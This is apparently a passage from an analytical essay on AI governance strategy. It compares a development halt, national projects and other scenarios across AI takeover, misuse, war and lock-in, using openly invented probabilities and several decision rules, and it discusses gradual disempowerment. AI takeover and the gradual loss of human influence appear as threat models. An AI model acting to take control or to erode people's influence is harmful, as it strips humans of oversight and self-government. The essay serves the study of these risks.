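Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios instead of three strategies. Besides a halt, they consider an American national project that races to superintelligence and takes control of AI worldwide, a light-touch world much like today's, and a world where countries slow one another down by threatening sabotage. MIRI still used the same four in a summary from April 2026. The 2025 ratings were:

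| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

A halt is rated at least as well as every other scenario on each risk, so giving the risks different weights cannot make another scenario win. Someone should prefer a halt whether they think war is ten times as bad as tyranny or the reverse. Only someone who gave no weight to either war or loss of control could consider another scenario equally good.

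The weights do affect the order of the other three. The threat of sabotage is rated at least as well as the national project on every risk, but light-touch development is rated better than both on war and worse than both on misuse. Someone who cares most about loss of control would put the threat of sabotage second, while someone who cares most about war would put light-touch development second.

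One reader objected that the table mixes recoverable harms, such as war and misuse, with extinction, and that policymakers may have to trade one kind against the other. Another participant agreed but pointed out that readers can weight the columns themselves. People concerned mainly with the long-term future should probably treat loss of control as worst, then bad lock-in, then misuse and war. The objection is sound, and it matters for anyone who thinks a halt is impossible and has to choose among the other options, but a halt comes out best under any weighting.

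Critics of a halt therefore have to dispute the ratings, the feasibility of a halt, or the choice of what to rate. Barnett and Scher say the ratings are their own analysis and follow mainly from how they describe the scenarios. In their halt scenario, countries coordinate to restrict AI, so a low risk of war is partly built into the description. The table has no row for a halt that countries attempt and fail to keep. "Difficult to implement" appears only in a separate list of drawbacks.

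Another reader gave a reason to doubt the low rating for war. Most states probably fear a rival with advanced AI more than misaligned AI. If the United States first centralised AI development to make a halt easier, other governments might see this as a bid for dominance.

Optimism about alignment is not enough to change the result. If every rating in the loss-of-control column were "low", a halt would still be at least as good as every alternative for all four risks. To change the result, an optimist would have to argue that a halt makes war or tyranny more likely than the ratings indicate, or count a drawback that has no column, most obviously delay. If AI could soon cure diseases that kill millions of people a year, a halt lasting decades would be terrible for many people alive today. Barnett and Scher do list slower benefits as a drawback.

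The ratings are also coarse. A halt and light-touch development both get "mid" for bad lock-in. If "mid" covered every chance from 5 to 20 per cent, the risk could be 18 per cent under a halt and 6 per cent under light-touch development, and someone who feared tyranny above all could reasonably prefer light-touch development. The weights are irrelevant only if scenarios with the same rating are about equally risky.

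### A comparison with numbers

The following example again compares one Western AGI project with several, and adds an attempted halt as a third option. All the chances are invented. To avoid double counting, a war that leads to a permanent regime or an AI takeover counts only as that outcome, so the war column covers only wars that people recover from. Outcomes are weighted by how bad they are, with AI takeover at 1 and lock-in and war at 0.5 each.

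| Strategy | AI takeover | Lock-in | War | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Several projects | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.290 |
| A halt that succeeds | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.105 |
| A halt that fails | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.380 |

For example, the expected harm from one project is 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275. This is slightly lower than the expected harm from several projects, because one project's lower risk of takeover outweighs its higher risk of tyranny.

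A failed halt is the worst case, since the race would resume with less trust and perhaps with many more chips. If the halt succeeds with probability s, its expected harm is

0.105s + 0.38(1 − s) = 0.38 − 0.275s.

This is below the 0.275 for one project if s is above about 0.38, so a government should try for a halt if it sees an even chance of success, but not if it sees a 1 in 4 chance.

That threshold depends heavily on how bad failure would be. If a failed halt left the world no worse off than having several projects (an expected harm of 0.29), a halt would need only about an 8 per cent chance of success. Designing an agreement to do little damage if it collapsed could therefore help as much as making it more likely to last.

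The choice between one project and several is also fragile. Several projects come out ahead if lock-in gets a weight above 0.75 and the weight for war stays at 0.5. They also come out ahead with the original weights if the risk of takeover with one project is 22 per cent instead of 20. Published estimates of the danger from AI range from below 1 per cent to over 90, so nobody can claim to know the takeover risk to within two percentage points. The example therefore gives no good reason to choose either option.

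The weight for war hardly matters here, because a recoverable war is about equally likely under one project and under several. Cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.05, as someone who cares mainly about permanent losses might, leaves one project ahead of several and lowers the halt's threshold only from 38 to 36 per cent. But if rivals found a single project so threatening that it raised the chance of war to 15 per cent, several projects would win with a weight of 0.5 and one project would win with a weight of 0.05. People who disagree about how bad a war would be should therefore check whether the strategies would change its likelihood before they argue about values.

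Someone who feared tyranny enough could reject even a guaranteed halt on these figures, though not on MIRI's ratings. The chance of lock-in is 8 per cent after a successful halt and 4 per cent with several projects, so having several projects is better if lock-in is more than about five times as bad as AI takeover. Few people would consider lock-in that much worse, but the result in MIRI's table depends heavily on giving both scenarios the same rating for lock-in.

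### Would a different decision rule change the answer?

Expected value is only one way to choose. A strict ranking, which philosophers call lexical priority, puts one consideration ahead of another no matter how much of the other is at stake. Kavka's disaster avoidance principle favours the lowest total chance of any disaster. In the example, the rules give these results:

| Rule | One project or several? | Chance of success a halt needs |
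|---|---|---|
| Expected value, original weights | One | 38% |
| Expected value, with lock-in as bad as takeover | Several | 40% |
| Strict ranking, with takeover first | One | 40% |
| Disaster avoidance | Several | 43% |

The decision rules disagree about whether to have one project or several, but they nearly agree about the halt, because a successful halt greatly reduces the largest risk and a failed one increases it. With these numbers, someone deciding whether to try for a halt should spend more time estimating its chance of success than choosing a decision rule.

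A strict ranking that puts avoiding AI takeover first is hard to defend. It would favour a project with a 20 per cent chance of takeover over one with a 25 per cent chance, even if the first led to permanent tyranny in all the other 80 per cent of cases. The Convergence ordering would work this way if a strategist applied its steps strictly, but the paper describes balancing priorities, so it was probably not meant to be used that way.

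The philosopher Michael Huemer explained why the problem is hard to fix. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considered what a strict ranking should imply when an action only might cause the higher-ranked harm. He found three possible answers, and each has a serious problem:

- Any chance of the harm rules the action out. Almost everything has some tiny chance of causing almost any harm, so hardly any action would be acceptable. A government could not accept a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of AI takeover to prevent a near-certain dictatorship.
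- Only certainty rules the action out. Since no AI policy is certain to cause a takeover, the ranking would never apply.
- The action is ruled out if the chance is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, and a government considers approving two very useful AI systems, each with an independent 0.6 per cent chance of taking over. Each approval is acceptable separately, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2 per cent, which is not.

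Huemer uses criminal trials to illustrate the last problem. Even if knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong, a court might convict whenever guilt seems likely enough. But anyone who sets up such a court system knows that it will eventually punish someone innocent. A risk threshold for AI would face the same problem, because regulators approve many systems over many years. They could limit the total risk, but would then have to decide which developers may impose it.

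Other philosophers defend strict rankings. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a mathematical version of the precautionary principle for severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change. A refined rule of this kind might avoid the absurd cases, but someone would still have to decide which risks are too small to count. For AI takeover, where estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, that decision could determine the result.

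Disaster avoidance seems better suited to AI, because Kavka designed it for people who can rank dangers but not measure them, but it still requires numerical estimates when a strategy lowers one danger and raises another. In the example, it favours several projects, which have a total chance of disaster of 33 per cent, against 35 for a single project. A strategist who knew only that a single project made takeover less likely and tyranny more likely could not tell which total was lower, because that requires comparing a fall of 5 percentage points with a rise of 6. The principle is more useful when one strategy lowers all the dangers, but then every sensible rule gives the same answer.

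Nick Bostrom proposed a similar rule, Maxipok, which says to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this rule can make things worse. In its main example, small terrorist groups could use bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government. That government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable forever.

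Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x stands for taking an action and b for not taking it. The change in expected value is then

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first term is the benefit of reducing the risk of catastrophe, and the second is the change in how good a surviving future would be. With K_b set at 1, the total for the world government is 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (−0.05) = −0.04. Bostrom's rule leaves out the second term, so it favours the world government even though the future is worth less with it. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, the same government would be worth having.

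Ignoring the second term would be reasonable if nearly every possible future were either extremely good or almost worthless. One argument for this view is that any reasonably good society would eventually work out what is right and become close to ideal. Forethought answers that an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid finding out. People might also spend vast wealth on mistaken moral goals, such as building endless temples to their favourite god. A permanent world regime could therefore fall anywhere between very bad and very good, so the average weight for lock-in is a poor guide to how good or bad any particular regime would be.

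One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, replied that supporters hold a much weaker version of the rule than the one under attack. The reader also argued that showing better actions exist is not enough without practical guidance for finding them. That is a fair criticism of the paper as a guide to daily decisions. But the paper's world government example is close to a real choice in AI strategy, because arguments for central control often rely on its power to prevent extinction.

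Another approach is to keep options open, which is most useful when new information is likely. Suppose the conditions for a halt are equally likely to be good, with a 70 per cent chance of success, or bad, with a 10 per cent chance. A government that has to choose now faces an average chance of 40 per cent, so trying for a halt has an expected harm of 0.27, only slightly better than one project. If it could find out which conditions held, it would try for a halt in the good case, at 0.1875, and choose one project in the bad case, at 0.275, for an average of about 0.23. Waiting is worthwhile, then, as long as it adds less than about 4 percentage points to the risk of AI takeover.

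This is the best argument for Barnett and Scher's more modest request that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Forethought makes related suggestions, such as international treaties that expire unless governments renew them. An expiry date could keep the emergency powers used to enforce a halt from becoming permanent. But every country would also know when the race might restart, and some would prepare for that date.

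Keeping an option open is useful only if people can still use it when they need it. If companies could reach superintelligence within two years and governments needed four years to build an off switch, waiting for better evidence would amount to choosing several projects. Waiting also won't help if the evidence never becomes clear.

### Dangers outside the three

A strategy could avoid great-power war, world tyranny and AI takeover and still go badly wrong. Forethought expects some choices to become permanent soon after AGI arrives, including the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. A democratic world could make these choices badly. The three outcomes also exclude smaller wars, which *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* links to the likelihood and severity of a loss of control over AI. If likelihood and severity each rose by a fifth, the expected harm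 would rise by 44 per cent.

The most discussed omission is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over society without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) contrasts this with the sudden takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. People influence large institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, institutions can prosper without satisfying people, and voting may not be enough to restore people's influence.

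Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen in several parts of society. In the economy, AI systems would replace workers and then managers. In culture, AI-generated content would crowd out human work and could exploit people's weaknesses. In politics, AI systems might run an efficient bureaucracy that no longer depended on public participation. Losses in one area could weaken people's ability to resist in another. For instance, a government that gets its income from taxing AI companies has less to fear from its citizens and can more easily ignore their calls for job protections.

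All of this could happen even if every AI system were aligned in the usual sense of doing what its owner wants, because every owner might have to use AI or lose business to competitors. Neither better alignment of individual systems nor safeguards against coups would solve the problem. Competition also drives value erosion, the fourth danger in Dafoe's 2018 list.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places human influence over where civilisation is going on a scale from 0 to 1. It defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence and having no realistic way to get it back, which could happen even if they stayed numerous and prosperous. People delegate decisions all the time, but they can usually change the rules or take the authority back. A country where AI systems write every budget would meet the definition only if its citizens could no longer replace or overrule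 those systems.

Gradual disempowerment might begin before AI systems can compete with people on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably first compete with teams of people and AI. Such a team might win because it is faster, even if its work reflects values that its human members would not have expressed without AI. Researchers can look for this effect in how people use AI today, which makes gradual disempowerment easier to study than a coup or a takeover. But a shift in what people write with an assistant is far from a permanent loss of influence over society.

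Sceptics question whether people would let gradual scenarios happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios treat technology as the main force in history. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that might stop it, such as protest movements, political conflict and people's dislike of being pushed. He expects major disruption to come partly from the belief that very powerful AI is near, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the run that ruins it. On this view, the slide would probably be uneven, and society might reverse it.

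Resistance works best while institutions still need people. A general strike is a much weaker threat when people do 5 per cent of the work than when they do 80 per cent. Jedlička is therefore most convincing about the early stages, and Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing about what happens if people wait too long. The conflict Jedlička expects could also lead back to the familiar dangers, since a frightened government might use AI to suppress protests.

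*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a rare guess about likelihood, putting gradual disempowerment at about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The essay also disputes that handing decisions to AI is always bad, since aligned AI might give people more real control over their situation. That could be true if people could still take the decisions back.

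Including gradual disempowerment could change the comparison between one project and several, because competition is one of its main causes. If the chance of gradual disempowerment were 2 per cent with one project and 6 per cent with several, the total chance of disaster would be 37 per cent with one and 39 per cent with several, so the disaster avoidance principle would now favour one project. If gradual disempowerment were only a tenth as likely as AI takeover, its chance would be about 2 per cent, which could change the result only if nearly all of that risk came from having several projects. A halt would probably reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment while it lasted, and Barnett and Scher count slower disruption of society among its advantages. But companies could keep using existing AI during a halt, so some people would still lose their jobs and, as a result, some of their influence.
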